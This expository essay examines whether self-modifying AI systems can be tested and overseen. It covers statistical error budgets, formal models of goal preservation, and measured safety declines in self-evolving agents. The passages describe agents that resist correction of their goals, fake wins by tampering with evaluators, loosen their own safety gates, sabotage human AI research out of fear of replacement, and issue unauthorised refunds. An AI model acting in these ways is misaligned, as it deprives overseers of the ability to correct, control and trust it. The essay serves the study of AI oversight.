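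An overseer outside the agent faces the same limit. The overseer can prove that the agent's system, T, is sound, but only by reasoning in a stronger system that assumes more than T does. The extra trust the overseer provides therefore depends on those added assumptions.

### What a trial can show

Chess programs are among the easiest software to test, because every game has a clear result and a computer can play thousands of them. Suppose a new version plays the old one 10,000 times, which takes a home computer about a day, and wins 5,050 games and loses 4,950. This lead could easily be luck. Between two equally good programs, the number of wins has a standard error of 50 (half the square root of 10,000), so 5,050 wins is one standard error above even. If the two versions were equally good, the new one would still win at least 5,050 games about one time in six.

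Statisticians often require a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors before they count it as real. An observed win rate of 51% reaches that threshold after about 9,600 games, and one of 50.5% after about 38,400, because halving the lead over 50% quadruples the number of games needed. These figures ignore draws, which would reduce the effect of luck. A new version whose true win rate is 50.5% has only about an even chance of reaching the threshold in 38,400 games, and would need roughly 78,000 games for an 80% chance.

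Harm is harder to test for than improvement, because average performance can rise while a rare failure gets worse. A tester needs about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a thousand uses. As a system grows more complex, the number of its possible internal states grows much faster than the number of its parts, so a fixed set of tests covers a shrinking share of what it might do. The system then has to spend more of its effort on testing or let bugs accumulate.

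A system that surpasses people also runs short of problems of known difficulty. It can compete against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did, but this works best where winning is clearly defined.

The chance of a mistake also compounds, as it does for false gains. If each accepted change has an independent 1% chance of doing harm that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such harm over 100 changes is about 63%. To keep that total below 5%, the chance for each change would have to be about 0.05%. This calculation counts trivial and disastrous harms equally, and a later change may repair an earlier one. But some harms, such as losing the ability to learn new things, don't appear in tests of present performance.

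### Testing a successor

A program that overwrites the code it is running may crash halfway through, so the usual method is to edit a copy and start it separately. The old version (the parent) then has to decide whether the new one (the child) should replace it. The parent has to check whether the child performs better, has new bugs and still has the same goals. It also has to be able to shut the child down if the child fails these checks.

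A large improvement makes it easier to prove that the child is better than its parent, but makes the other tasks harder. A child that wins 51% of its games must play thousands to prove it is better, while one that wins nearly all of them needs only a handful. But a child much more capable than its parent may also be able to resist a shutdown. Testing it in a simulation would take a lot of computing power, and the child might behave differently if it realised it was in one. Finally, the parent has to switch itself off in favour of the child, and it might refuse.

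Versions of the 2025 coding agents did not struggle against each other. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, ordinary software started and stopped each version. The problem becomes serious if versions can influence the process that selects them. An outside overseer would then have one advantage over the parent version, because the overseer has no stake in which version survives.

### A budget for mistakes

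Statisticians partly address compounding by limiting the total chance of error across all the changes instead of the chance for each one. Wu and colleagues applied this to self-improvement. Their Statistical Gödel Machine still requires justification for a change before the system adopts it, but accepts a statistical test instead of a proof.

The designers set a limit, δ, on the chance that the system *ever* adopts a change that isn't an improvement. Each test of a change uses up part of δ, whether or not the change passes. Under one schedule, test number k gets δ/[k(k+1)]. If δ is 5%, the first test has at most a 2.5% chance of passing a change that isn't an improvement, the second 0.83% and the tenth about 0.045%. These chances never add up to more than 5%, however many tests the system runs. The limit holds even though the tests aren't independent, since every accepted change affects what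 the system tries next.

The guarantee holds only if the system fixes the candidate, the scoring method and the size of its share of the budget before it sees any results. It must then compare the old and new versions on freshly drawn test items. The candidate must not be able to touch the evaluator, the confirmation data or the record of how much of the budget has been used. A Statistical Gödel Machine therefore can't freely rewrite its own verifier, much as Eurisko couldn't modify the "meta-level" that Lenat protected.

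Wu and colleagues tested the method on a small numerical problem, in which a program chose how finely to divide an interval when estimating 36 integrals. They ran it 2,000 times, with 40 proposed changes in each run. When the program accepted any change that did better on a quick check of eight tasks, 76.5% of the runs adopted at least one change that was no improvement. With the error budget, no run did, and the final success rate was slightly higher (77.7% against 75.8%), but this took about nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test for each change, with no overall budget, also let through no such changes and needed slightly fewer evaluations than the error budget.

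In four artificial settings with noisier results, the budget did reduce errors. Between 0.15% and 0.20% of runs adopted a change that wasn't an improvement, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% under the plain 5% test. Nearly all of the plain test's extra errors were changes that had no effect, rather than harmful ones. But the budgeted system ended with lower performance in all four settings because it rejected more real improvements. In one type of test, the chance of confirming a modest gain fell from 28.7% at the ordinary 5% level to 4.6% at the level allowed for a tenth attempt.

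Much of that loss came from a cap of 512 observations per test. By a formula from Wu and colleagues, about 203,000 paired comparisons are enough for an 80% chance of confirming a gain of one percentage point at the first attempt. The tenth attempt would need about 327,000, and the thousandth about 577,000. The number of comparisons needed therefore rises only gradually, if the system can keep collecting more evidence. A gain of half a point needs four times as many comparisons. But if there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from each attempt can be, the expected number of accepted changes is finite, so improvement eventually stops.

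Another trial used a real learning system, a neural network that classifies photographs. The first proposed change raised accuracy on the development images by 11.7 percentage points. In 25,000 fresh comparisons, the new version was right and the old one wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so the system adopted the change. The second change raised development accuracy by 0.4 points, but the corresponding counts in its confirmation test were 401 and 405, so the system rejected it. Two attempts are far too few to estimate an error rate, and an ordinary 5% test would have made the same decisions. Wu and colleagues also declined to count several improvements from their earlier experiments as certified, because the records didn't support the claim.

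The method can't correct a bad objective or limit the size of a rare disaster. A change that raises the average score but adds a small chance of catastrophe can legitimately pass. According to Wu and colleagues, a later framework, SEA (2026), reuses their way of spending the budget inside a broader agent. SEA does not prove that the combination stays safe when the agent's changes alter the data it receives.

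### When an automatic test is enough

Much of this difficulty disappears if the evaluator checks everything the makers care about. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to write and revise programs, scores each program automatically, and builds on the ones that do well. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. Anyone can check that the method works by going through the algebra, without trusting AlphaEvolve or knowing how it found the answer.

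Google also used AlphaEvolve to speed up part of the training of its Gemini models, which AlphaEvolve runs on. This is a small step towards recursive self-improvement. It didn't require anyone to trust the system's judgement, because a faster routine that gives the same answers is an improvement regardless of who wrote it.

AlphaEvolve's evaluator checked the programs that AlphaEvolve wrote, but not AlphaEvolve itself. If AlphaEvolve changed how it chose which ideas to pursue, algebra could not show whether the change was good. Its makers would have to see how it performed on later problems, and those results would be subject to sampling error. The Darwin Gödel Machine does edit the agent itself, but it relies on software tests that try only selected cases.

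How complete an evaluator can be depends on the goal.

| Goal | What an automatic test can settle | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply matrices in fewer steps | Whether the method is exact and how many steps it takes | Almost nothing |
| Find a shorter route through a network | Which of two routes is shorter | Whether a still shorter one exists |
| Make a computing routine faster | Its speed and its outputs on the inputs tried | Other inputs and other machines |
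| Recognise objects in photographs | Accuracy on a fixed set of photographs | Photographs from elsewhere |
| Fix faults in software | Whether the chosen tests pass | Whatever the tests don't cover |
| Give good advice over many years | Very little | Most of what matters |

Schmidhuber similarly distinguished problems whose solutions are quick to verify from the problem of earning reward over a whole lifetime. For the first kind, a system can try candidate programs one after another until one works. For the second, a complete test of a single program would take the system's entire life, so the system has to predict which program will do well, as does anyone who supervises it.

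## When an agent would damage its own goals or ability to learn

The argument's third premise is that some changes damage the goals, learning or judgement a system would need in order to notice the damage. The main objection is that a capable agent would avoid such changes, because its present goals give it a reason to.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known version of this objection in 2008. He argued that any sufficiently intelligent system has a drive to preserve its goals. If a chess-playing agent turned itself into one that only collected stamps, it would win fewer games. The agent's current goals therefore give it a reason not to make that change. If Omohundro is right, designers don't need to add special protection for an agent's goals.

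### When an agent protects its goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds only for agents that value the future in a particular way.

At each step, an agent in their model acts on the world and chooses its policy for the next step. A policy is a rule that picks an action based on everything that has happened so far. At any step, the agent may instead change its utility function, which gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximize its total score, but it multiplies a score n steps away by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The highest possible total is therefore 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

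Everitt and colleagues compared three agents. In the table, t is the current step, k ranges over t and all later steps, and u_t is the agent's current utility function.

| Agent | Total it tries to maximise | Policy it expects to follow later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | Sum of γ^(k−t) × u_(k+1), so it scores each step by the utility function it will have by then | Its present one |
| Ignorant | Sum of γ^(k−t) × u_t, so it scores every step by its present utility function | Its present one, whatever changes it makes |
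| Realistic | Sum of γ^(k−t) × u_t, as for the ignorant agent | The one it will really have by then |

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug. By typing a certain command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always gives the top score. Suppose the agent has ten games left, gets a point for each win and normally wins eight, but would play carelessly after the rewrite and win one. Without discounting, the three agents would value the rewrite as follows.

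| Agent | Value of staying the same | Value it gives the rewrite | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Rewrites itself |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either, since it sees no difference |
| Realistic | 8 | 1 | Stays the same |

Any of the three would win only one game after the rewrite, but only the realistic agent takes this into account.

Everitt and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to give itself a utility function that is always satisfied. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep enjoying its score, and may be hard for people to stop. An ignorant agent is indifferent between all self-modifications, so it may make a disastrous one by accident. If a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every policy it later adopts is as good as its first by its original utility function.

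The last result is proved by contradiction. Suppose the agent adopted a new policy that would do worse in some situation that could arise. Keeping the old policy would then have had a higher value, which contradicts the assumption that the agent chooses perfectly. The result covers only situations that the agent can reach by its own choices. A changed policy may do terribly in other situations, but in the model this never matters.

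Hibbard had proved something similar in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but he showed only that *some* best policy leaves the agent unchanged. That is also true of the ignorant agent, which by its own reckoning does just as well if it leaves itself alone. Everitt and colleagues showed that *every* best policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes. Their result is more useful because a designer can't choose which of several equally good policies the agent will follow.

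Omohundro's argument works for an agent that foresees what its changes will do and judges them by its present goals, but it doesn't cover every worry. For example, a realistic chess agent wouldn't change its utility function, but it might still tamper with the chess program to make it report false wins.

### The drawbacks of preserving goals

An agent that preserves its goals also preserves any mistakes in them. If the designers want to correct a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist because, judged by its present goals, the correction would make the future worse. It resists corrupting the function for the same reason.

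A realistic agent may also damage its own ability to learn. Some designers want an agent to start with a rough idea of what people value and revise it as it learns more. Everitt and colleagues pointed out that if this revision changes the utility function, a realistic agent will want to stop it and keep its first rough idea forever. They described a similar problem with exploration. Agents need to try unpromising actions occasionally in case their picture of the world is wrong, but each such action lowers the score they expect, so an agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring.

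This complicates the third premise but helps the overall argument. An agent that successfully protects its goals won't ruin them by accident, but it also makes its designers' errors harder to correct. That is a reason to check the goals before the agent can protect them.

### An agent missing from its own model

Programmers can easily build an ignorant agent by mistake. They often treat an agent and its world as separate, with actions going out and observations coming back. An agent built on that assumption cannot represent the possibility that an action might change the agent itself.

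The usual example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter, one of Everitt's co-authors, proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every explanation of its observations that a computer program could generate. But no program can compute AIXI, so none of these explanations includes AIXI. Such an agent might drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen, because its model doesn't predict that the anvil would end its observations. Agent theorists call this the anvil problem.

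Everitt and colleagues count physical damage of this kind as self-modification in their model. One of their examples is a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. The rover didn't set out to change its policy, but it will behave differently from then on.

Trial and error is a poor way for an agent to learn not to destroy itself, because it can't learn from a mistake that destroys it. A trainer could penalise it for minor damage, and it might learn to associate heavy objects near its casing with low scores. But it wouldn't know the reason for the pattern, so it might still overheat its processor or delete a file it needs to start up. If the agent is a rover, an engineer who knows where its computer is can forbid the dangerous actions. This is perhaps the clearest case in which an overseer has knowledge the agent lacks, because the overseer's model of the world includes the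 agent.

### Small errors of judgement

Even an agent that foresees the effects of its changes may not choose perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examined what happens to the reassuring result for realistic agents when the agent is slightly imperfect. They calculated the most that each of four kinds of imperfection could reduce the agent's performance.

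The table gives their formulas, with examples in which γ is 0.99 and the highest possible total is 100. In each formula, ε is the size of the error.

| Imperfection | Most the agent can lose from step t onwards | Example | Over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It makes imperfect choices, so that at the start its expected total is up to ε below the best | The smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1−γ) | With ε = 1: 1 at the start, 2 at step 70, all 100 by about step 460 | Grows exponentially to the maximum |
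| Its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step | 2ε/(1−γ) | With ε = 0.01: 2 | Constant |
| It misjudges the chances of what it will observe by up to ε at each step | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | With ε = 0.01: 99.5 | Constant |
| It discounts the future too heavily (γ* is the correct factor, and k is the number of steps in which γ^k falls to a half) | About (2γ*^k − 1)/(1−γ*) | With γ* = 0.999: about 867 out of 1,000 | Constant |

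Discounting makes imperfect choices get worse over time. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a loss of 100 that begins 459 steps from now counts as slightly less than 1 today, so an agent whose choices need only be within 1 of the best may accept a plan that leads to it. Tětek and colleagues constructed such an agent, which switches to a slightly different policy at every step. With these numbers, its policies choose the right action for 459 steps and the wrong one forever after, yet at the start the plan is valued at 99 out of 100. Heavier discounting speeds up the decline: if γ is 0.9, an agent that starts within 1% of the best can lose everything in about 45 steps.

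The other three imperfections don't get worse when agents can rewrite themselves, because those agents still choose perfectly by their own (mistaken) standards and never adopt a policy that looks worse to them. The losses can still be large from the start. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the agent's predictions could lose it nearly everything. The formula gives an upper limit, but even in a case that Tětek and colleagues constructed, the agent loses about two-thirds of the total. The score in that case depends on an unbroken run of good outcomes, so small errors accumulate.

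The model assumes that an agent with mistaken beliefs is wrong about the outside world but knows exactly which policy it is switching to. A system that rewrites its own code and misjudges how the new code will behave instead resembles the agent that makes imperfect choices, for which there is no lasting guarantee. Knowing that its judgement is imperfect would not necessarily help such an agent, because, as Tětek and colleagues noted, its reasoning about its own errors would be subject to the same errors.

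The exponential decline is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues said that real agents needn't do so badly. If the makers cared as little about the distant future as the agent does, the loss wouldn't matter to them either. The comparison also slightly favors agents that can't rewrite themselves, because it assumes that they stay within ε of the best at every step. A policy that never changes could also behave well for 459 steps and then fail.

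The model also leaves out people who might correct the agent. Suppose an overseer checked the agent every 100 steps and restored an earlier version unless its prospects were within 1 of the best. By the same formula, the expected loss just before a check would be at most about 2.7, instead of 100. The overseer would need a way to measure the agent's long-term prospects, which is the hard part. But the example shows that supervision could work without preventing every bad change, if the overseer catches the decline early enough.

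### Changes that destroy the ability to learn

An agent could keep its goals and still lose its ability to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies how this might happen to a learner that can change its own design. It describes a "utility-learning tension", in which the agent approves a change because it raises the agent's utility on the evidence so far, but the change may remove the conditions that make learning possible.

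Their definitions come from the standard statistical theory of learning. A learner sees labelled examples and picks a predictor from some family. The family is learnable if, for any small numbers ε and δ, some number of examples guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen predictor's error rate is within ε of the best in the family. The same number must work for any source of examples, as long as each example comes independently from the same unchanging source.

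Capacity describes how flexible the family is. It is usually measured by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible yes-or-no pattern. For example, rules that label every number above some cut-off "yes" have capacity 1. They can label a single point either way, but with two points they can never label the lower "yes" and the higher "no". Rules that label a number "yes" wherever a polynomial of degree d is positive have capacity d + 1. At degree 19 they can match any labels on 20 points, even random ones, so a perfect fit to 20 examples is no evidence that the learner has found a real pattern.

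Wang and colleagues pooled the predictors from every family that an agent could reach by following its own rule for approving changes. Their main theorem is that this pooled family is learnable if and only if its capacity is finite. For example, an agent might raise the degree of its polynomials by one whenever this improved the fit. If nothing stopped the process, the pool would have infinite capacity even though each family in it had finite capacity.

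This result is weaker than it may sound. It applies the standard theorem about a fixed family to the pool. When capacity is unlimited, no single number of examples is enough in every case, but the agent may still learn well in many. For growing families, statisticians also have methods that penalise complexity and give weaker guarantees. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that modern neural networks often do much better than such worst-case theory predicts.

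They also proved that some agents will destroy their own learnability, but the proof needs strong assumptions. The agent's utility must rise whenever its capacity does, and some available change must always raise capacity without making the fit worse. It isn't surprising that an agent rewarded for capacity keeps adding it. Without that reward, the theorem still shows that an agent can destroy its learnability if nothing limits its capacity, but it doesn't show that the agent will do so.

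An agent can also harm its ability to learn by reducing its memory. Wang and colleagues gave the example of a learner that moves to a machine with a small fixed memory. The cut-off rules above are very easy to learn, but a learner whose memory has only eight possible states can remember at most eight cut-offs. If the right cut-off could be any whole number, the learner will often have no way to store it. A system told to reduce its running costs might make such a change and not detect the problem until it had to learn something new.

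### Two gates

To prevent unlimited growth, Wang and colleagues proposed that every change should pass two tests, which they called gates:

1. **Validation.** The new predictor's error rate on separate test data must be lower than the old one's by at least 2ε_V + τ. Here ε_V is the most by which a measured error rate is likely to differ from the true one, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having.
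2. **Capacity.** The new family must lie inside a larger family that the designers fixed in advance, whose capacity suits the amount of data.

Suppose that measured error rates are accurate to within two percentage points and the designers want each change to reduce the true error by at least one point. The agent must then accept a change only if the measured error falls by at least five points, because the measurements before and after the change could together overstate the improvement by four. With high probability, every change the agent accepts will then be a real improvement of at least one point, however many changes it tries. If the true error starts at 20% and the best predictor in the fixed family has an error of 5%, the agent can accept at most 15 changes.

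The test data can be reused for later changes, unlike in the Statistical Gödel Machine, which needs fresh comparisons. But the designers have to choose the larger family before they see the test data, and they have to know its capacity. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate that capacity for an agent that can change its code, tools and memory at once. Limiting the capacity of each family separately isn't enough, because many small families combined can still be very large.

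The gates also have to stay in place. An agent that can edit them may have an incentive to loosen them, because they block changes that would raise its utility. Wang and colleagues suggested making the gates impossible to edit, enforcing them from outside, or requiring any change to them to preserve the limit on capacity. They didn't claim to have solved the problem of protecting the gates.

The 2025 paper contains proofs but no experiment. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, a later paper by the same researchers (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), reports a small experiment. They trained one program on an artificial classification task up to a fixed limit and let another continue past it. The two programs were almost equally accurate, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The gap between training data and new data in loss, the error measure that training reduces, was 0.030 for the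 program that stopped and 0.058 for the one that continued.

The researchers then gave both programs the same small set of corrections. Accuracy on other, similar cases rose by 0.50 percentage points in the program that had stopped training and 0.44 in the one that had continued. Both differences go in the direction the theory predicts, but they are smaller than the spreads the researchers reported (about 0.035 for the gap and 0.35 percentage points for the correction). The programs also didn't change their own design and differed only in how long they were trained. Wang and colleagues called the experiment a toy example and didn't present it as evidence about leading AI systems. It shows a possible way to measure the loss of learning ability, but it is weak evidence that self-modification causes that loss.

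### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, takes the objection from goal preservation further in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), where he argues that a capable AI would have good reason to avoid improving itself at all. People fear that a more capable AI might have goals that conflict with theirs, and an AI considering a more capable successor faces much the same risk.

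Salib argues that an AI can't easily avoid this danger by giving the successor its own goals, because the goals an AI ends up with may differ from the objective its makers trained it on. Suppose an AI trained to produce paper clips comes to value bending metal. It trains a successor on the same objective, and the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but to the first AI it is a rival that uses up metal. The first AI also can't simply copy its real goals into the successor, because they are spread over billions of weights that it can't interpret.

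Some evidence suggests that trained goals drift in this way. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI learned to open chests with keys in a setting where chests outnumbered keys. When researchers moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. An exact copy would avoid this problem because it needs no new training, but Salib thinks it could still compete with the original. If the AI values the metal that *it* bends, its copy will value the metal that the *copy* bends.

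Salib argued that whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on which of three abilities comes first: improving itself, recognising the risk, or making a successor share its goals. He considered all six orders and thought it most likely that an AI would recognise the risk first and solve the problem of shared goals last. In that case, it would stop at roughly human ability until it had a safe way to continue. He also argued that AIs might cooperate to hold back, for example by showing one another their code.

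The argument is much less convincing for a system with a poor model of itself. To recognise the risk, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a changed version might have different ones. Salib replied that deliberate self-improvement needs the same understanding, since an agent that isn't aware of its goals wouldn't know what to improve. But a system doesn't need to be aware of its goals if somebody else supplies a score. Eurisko modified its rules without understanding what Lenat wanted, and the Darwin Gödel Machine worked to improve its results on tests that people had chosen. Salib's definition of self-improvement excludes such systems, though he accepted in a footnote that people might use AI without this awareness to improve AI, and he called that a serious danger.

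A system might also understand the general risk but miss a particular case. Salib reported that GPT-4 could readily explain why an AI might fear a more capable AI. But a system that can explain this might still not realise that a proposed change to its own memory, which looks like routine tidying, will alter its later behaviour. Salib's argument is about whether an AI would choose to become something new, whereas the third premise is mostly about accidents. The caution he describes gives the least protection to a newly built system, which has no record of how its changes turn out.

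If Salib is right about more capable systems, their caution wouldn't necessarily be good for people. An AI that feared replacement would have a reason to resist its makers' corrections. Salib suggested that AIs might sabotage human research into better AI by adding bugs or corrupting data. He presented this as possibly good, since it might prevent people from building something worse, but it would also mean that overseers had lost control of the research.

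### How far this applies to present systems

No present system closely matches the idealised agents in the proofs, which have an explicit utility function and consider the whole future when they decide whether to modify themselves. Language models have nothing that clearly corresponds to this. Ordinary training also mostly falls outside what the proofs cover. Everitt and colleagues noted that a standard program that learns from rewards doesn't modify itself in their sense, because a single fixed rule determines how its behaviour depends on its experience.

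Systems that edit their own code come closer. But when a system keeps edits based on their test scores, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, its selection process doesn't account for damage the tests don't measure, and neither does the ignorant agent.

The same goes for Salib's prediction. Language models now write much of the code for their successors, but this doesn't necessarily show that AI is unafraid of improvement. These models may not have lasting goals that a successor could threaten, or may not connect the work with their own future. The theory doesn't establish which explanation is right or estimate how often real systems damage themselves.

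According to the theory, anyone relying on a system to preserve its goals would first have to establish that it accurately predicts the effects of changes it makes to itself, judges them by its present goals, and makes very few errors in doing so. They would also have to establish that those goals are the right ones. High test scores don't establish any of this. An overseer could learn more by asking the system to predict the effects of each change beforehand, including effects on abilities the change wasn't meant to touch, and recording how often it was right.

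## What has gone wrong in systems that retrain or rewrite themselves

Since 2025, several research groups have looked for self-inflicted damage in real systems by testing them before and after a period of self-modification.

A system that retrains or rewrites itself sometimes gets worse at its task, sometimes gets better at the task but less safe, and occasionally improves in both respects. Loss of ability is the less worrying failure, because it lowers scores the system already tracks, so even a simple rule could detect it and restore an earlier version. When ability rises and safety falls, those scores go up, and the same rule would keep the change. The third premise is mainly about such cases.

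### Systems that get worse at their own task

A system that retrains itself can lose what it learned earlier, as happened with SEAL, a language model that writes its own training material. SEAL writes notes on each new passage it reads, then updates its weights by training on those notes. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave it a series of passages and kept testing it on the earlier ones. Its scores on these gradually fell as it made more updates, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The model didn't collapse completely, and its training hadn't rewarded it for remembering.

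An older worry is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get steadily worse. Suppose a word appears in one sentence in a thousand, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The word has about a 37% chance of appearing in none of them. If the successor learns only from those sentences, it never sees the word and can't pass it on. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) demonstrated this kind of decline in a small language model trained over several generations, each on text from the one before.

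However, the decline was minor when they kept 10% of the original human text in each round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that errors kept growing if each generation's output replaced the older data, but stayed bounded if it was added to that data. Model collapse is therefore a real danger for a system that learns only from itself, but keeping older data is a fairly simple way to limit it and doesn't require anyone to approve each change.

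Newer systems create their own practice problems. In R-Zero, for example, one copy of a language model writes questions and another answers them, and the most common answer among several attempts counts as correct. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that such training may collapse after early gains, and attributes this to repetition that the usual rules for variety don't catch. These rules compare questions only within the current batch, so the system can repeat questions from earlier batches. They also compare wording, so they miss differently worded questions that need the same reasoning.

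Some outside material seems to help here too. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, added a small share of human-labelled examples from a collection of 232,000. The starting model averaged 49.9 across nine reasoning tests, and R-Zero raised this to 53.7. With 1% of the examples (about 2,300) the average was 55.1, and with 5% it was 56.7.

Yu and colleagues also changed how the system chose questions of suitable difficulty, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human examples. SPICE, another system they compared, based its questions on a large collection of documents and scored 55.4. With a smaller starting model, SPICE did better than either version that used human-labelled examples. The important factor may be information from outside the loop, whether or not a person has labelled it.

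### Systems that get more capable and less safe

The main study of safety, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), introduced the term "misevolution" for self-modification that leads to unintended and undesirable results. It examined four kinds of change in self-improving systems built by other researchers: changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow (how a system divides a task into steps and combines the results).

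The table gives one or two results for each kind of change. "7B" means the model has about seven billion weights. SEAgent and SE-Agent are unrelated systems.

| What changed | System | Ability, before and after | Safety, before and after | Safety with the proposed remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Absolute Zero (7B base model) | Maths problems solved: 64.8% → 74.4% | Safe responses to harmful requests: 64.0% → 59.5% | 62.75% |
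| Weights | SEAgent | Word-processing tasks completed: 4.4% → 31.8% | Unsafe tasks completed: 39.5% → 55.3% | No result |
| Memory | SE-Agent | Software problems solved: 46% → 60% | Requests for malicious code refused: 99.4% → 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Agents built on eight models | No result | Cases with unsafe use of self-made tools: 65.5% on average, with no earlier value | No result |
| Workflow | AFlow | Coding problems solved: 81.6% → 93.3% | Requests for malicious code refused: 36.3% → 5.6% | 13.1% |

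Absolute Zero sets itself coding tasks, solves them, and runs the code to check the answers. The share of safe responses to 400 harmful requests fell from 64.0% to 59.5%. That is 18 more unsafe responses, and a single result of that size could be partly luck. But Shao and colleagues tested four Absolute Zero models on three general safety tests, one of which has more than 21,000 questions, and every model got worse on every test. The two coding models also almost stopped refusing requests for malicious code. The 7B version refused 31.3% of them before training and 0.6% afterwards.

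Training on harmless problems can weaken a model's earlier safety training. The researchers looked at the tasks and solutions that one model had produced and found ordinary coding work, with nothing obviously harmful. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate the correct solutions, without the rewards and self-play of the original method. The copy responded safely to 52.25% of the harmful requests, compared with 63.5% for the self-play version and 70.5% for the starting model.

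An overseer who read every training example would probably have approved them all, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise self-improvement by inspecting the training data. The damage appeared only when someone tested the resulting model on something other than coding.

A short round of extra safety training on 1,000 examples recovered 3.25 of the 4.5 percentage points that the 7B base model had lost. The examples came from an outside dataset, so the system didn't repair itself.

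The result for SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer, is harder to interpret. An agent that has become much better at using software will complete more tasks of every kind, including unsafe ones, so greater skill may explain part of the rise from 39.5% to 55.3%. Skill can't explain the whole rise, because the original agent refused some harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, while the retrained agent carried out such instructions and clicked on the sites. It had apparently lost some of its ability to recognise risks, which is close to what we would expect if the third premise is true.

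*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed models from three families as they trained themselves by two methods. The models refused 96–99% of harmful requests at the start and around 70–75% after 500 steps, with most of the fall in the first 200. The paper calls this an inherent risk of unconstrained self-improvement. "Inherent" is probably too strong, since some other self-trained models have become better at refusing harmful requests.

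### Harm from memory, workflow and tools

A system can become less safe without any change to its weights. SE-Agent saves strategies from earlier software tasks and consults them later. After three rounds, its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of requests for which it was counted as producing the code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and the remaining quarter fell between refusing and producing it.

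Some of this effect may come from the prompt. Before the change, the agent received one line describing it as a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards it also received its stored strategies and instructions to use them to complete the current task, which may have encouraged it to treat a malicious request as another engineering problem. A reminder that the strategies were "for reference only" raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, which reversed less than a third of the drop. The reminder didn't reduce the number of ordinary software problems the agent solved.

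*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also kept the model fixed and let agents build up memories of harmless tasks on the web and in a simulated household. According to a later survey, *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), the agents became more likely to carry out harmful requests. Adding memories of refusals helped, but the agents then refused too often.

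An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its memory about what its makers want. Shao and colleagues gave agents invented records of past successes and failures in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one case, the records showed a 99.5% success rate for refunds, and when a customer asked about the exchange policy, the agent refunded their last order. In one run of 40 such cases, the researchers' automated judge found 14 unsafe or inappropriate responses from GPT-5 and 39 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the models behaved this way without the memories.

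People had written these records to be misleading, so the experiment shows how agents respond to bad lessons, but not how often they learn them. In a smaller simulation, a customer-service agent built up its own memories over 100 rounds. It behaved stably until around round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. An overseer who read that memory entry might have seen the problem, whereas nobody could have found Absolute Zero's problem by reading its training data.

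AFlow tries different ways of organising calls to a language model and keeps those that solve more problems. After 20 rounds, its best design made three independent attempts at each task and then chose one. This is a sensible way to write better code, but it also gives the model three chances to comply with a harmful request, which explains the workflow result.

If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of refusing, as the original single attempt did, and the system chooses a refusal only when all three attempts refuse, the chance of a refusal is 0.363³, or about 4.8%. This is close to the 5.6% that the researchers measured. Some requests are more likely than others to prompt a refusal, so the attempts probably aren't independent, and this may not be the whole explanation. The chooser also favoured more detailed answers, and in one case it chose a program that contacted a malicious server over one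 that only printed a message.

Nothing in this design looks dangerous. Telling the chooser to avoid harmful answers raised the refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%. Shao and colleagues pointed out that people can make this kind of fix only after they notice the problem, because nobody knows in advance which workflow the system will invent.

The evidence on tools is weaker. Each of 25 tests gave an agent a harmless task that might lead it to write a tool, then a similar task where careless use of the tool could do harm. For example, a tool that unpacks archive files might later receive an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Depending on the model, the agents behaved unsafely in 56% to 76% of cases. But the tests didn't include agents that wrote new code for each task, which might have been just as careless. The clear added risk from self-modification is that the agent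 keeps a flawed tool and uses it again.

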